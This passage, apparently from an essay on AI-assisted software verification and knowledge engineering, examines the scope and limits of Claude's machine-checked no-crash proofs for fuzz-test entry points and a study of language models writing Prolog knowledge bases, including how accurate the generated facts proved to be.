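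EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs and all inputs under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could cover them all. The proofs are 180 million lines long, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), says that a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or roughly 33 for each instruction. The proofs are too long for anyone to read, but nobody needs to because a program checks them.

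But the guarantee is narrow. It applies only to test programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few desktop computers use, and only to programs that run one sequence of instructions at a time. It assumes that the researchers' models of the processor and of the Linux operating system are accurate. The proof doesn't cover library functions that the test programs never call, or applications that call the library from several threads at once or on a larger file than the tests use.

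Checking only that a program doesn't crash is also a weak test. A decompression library that turned every file into an empty one would pass. To rule that out, someone has to specify what the library should produce. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that one decompression program in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for its format. This is a much stronger result, but it was possible because engineers had already agreed on a precise standard. Most software has no such standard, and its users may want different things from it.

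There can also be faults in anything a proof assumes to be correct. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a researcher fed generated inputs to a decompression program that had a Lean proof. The proof did not cover the Lean runtime, the software that the program ran on, and he found a memory error there.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. Their company sells verification services, so it benefits from this view, but the example of the 123 libraries supports it. Claude could write 180 million lines of proof partly because people had already chosen the test programs and hardly anyone would dispute "no crash" as a requirement.

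### Language models that write knowledge bases

A language model can also write the contents of an expert system, which people then inspect and a conventional program runs. *When Prolog meets generative models* (2023) proposed this for planning robots' actions. Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026) give the fullest recent description in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which revises a 2025 paper.

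The user chooses a topic, the maximum number of related concepts to request at each step, and the number of steps. If the topic is "Plato", the program prompts a language model for related concepts and the relations between them. It translates the reply into facts in Prolog, a logic programming language, using a fixed set of relations. A typical fact is written_by(hamlet, william_shakespeare). The program removes duplicates, stores the model's explanations as comments, and repeats the process for each new concept. Finally, it checks the syntax, and an expert can read and correct the file.

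This is far faster than interviewing specialists. Garrido-Merchán and Puente report that requesting 30 concepts per step for two steps beyond the original topic yields about 25,000 facts in an hour. They put the cost at $10.50, although the prices they quote imply nearly $50. Even the higher figure is far less than the cost of the 15 person-years of work that went into INTERNIST-I.

The accuracy test used generated knowledge bases on 25 topics in history, literature and philosophy. Ten random lines from each were compared with encyclopaedias and academic sources. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was right on 248 of the 250 lines and GPT-4.1 on 249. If the lines are independent, two errors in 250 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

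However, the test was fairly easy. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about Plato and the First World War, and would probably have done worse on obscure topics. Some lines were Prolog utilities that stated no fact about the subject. One permitted relation was "related to", which is true of almost any two concepts in the same field. The score didn't count omissions, so a knowledge base with ten correct facts about Plato would have scored as well as one with a thousand correct facts.

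In a second test, a program compared 76 facts from GPT-4.1 with Wikidata, a large public database. It confirmed 36 and marked 26 as contradicted. On inspection, 24 of those 26 facts were correct. In one case, the program had looked up the 1948 film of *Hamlet* instead of the play. The paper therefore reports an accuracy of 60 out of 62, excluding the 14 facts the program could not check. The program raised 12 false alarms for each real error, so a person still had to judge the facts it marked as contradicted.

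Garrido-Merchán and Puente also loaded files on 25 other topics into a Prolog system and queried each for one concept. All of them ran, which shows that the files work as programs, but neither test required an expert system to solve a problem such as diagnosing a patient or configuring a computer. The files consist mainly of facts and labelled links. A fact that one concept "implies" another produces no new conclusion until someone writes a rule that uses it. MYCIN's rules, by contrast, combined several conditions and specified how strongly they supported a conclusion.

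The method makes the model's knowledge easier to inspect and repair. Once an expert corrects a fact it stays corrected, and the same question always gets the same answer. But the expert has to find the errors first. If 0.8% of 25,000 facts are wrong, the file contains about 200 errors, and reading it all at ten seconds per line would take almost 70 hours. Prolog also treats whatever it cannot prove as false. If the model left out the fact that Plato wrote the *Laws*, Prolog will answer "false" when a user asks whether he did, with no sign that the knowledge base is incomplete.
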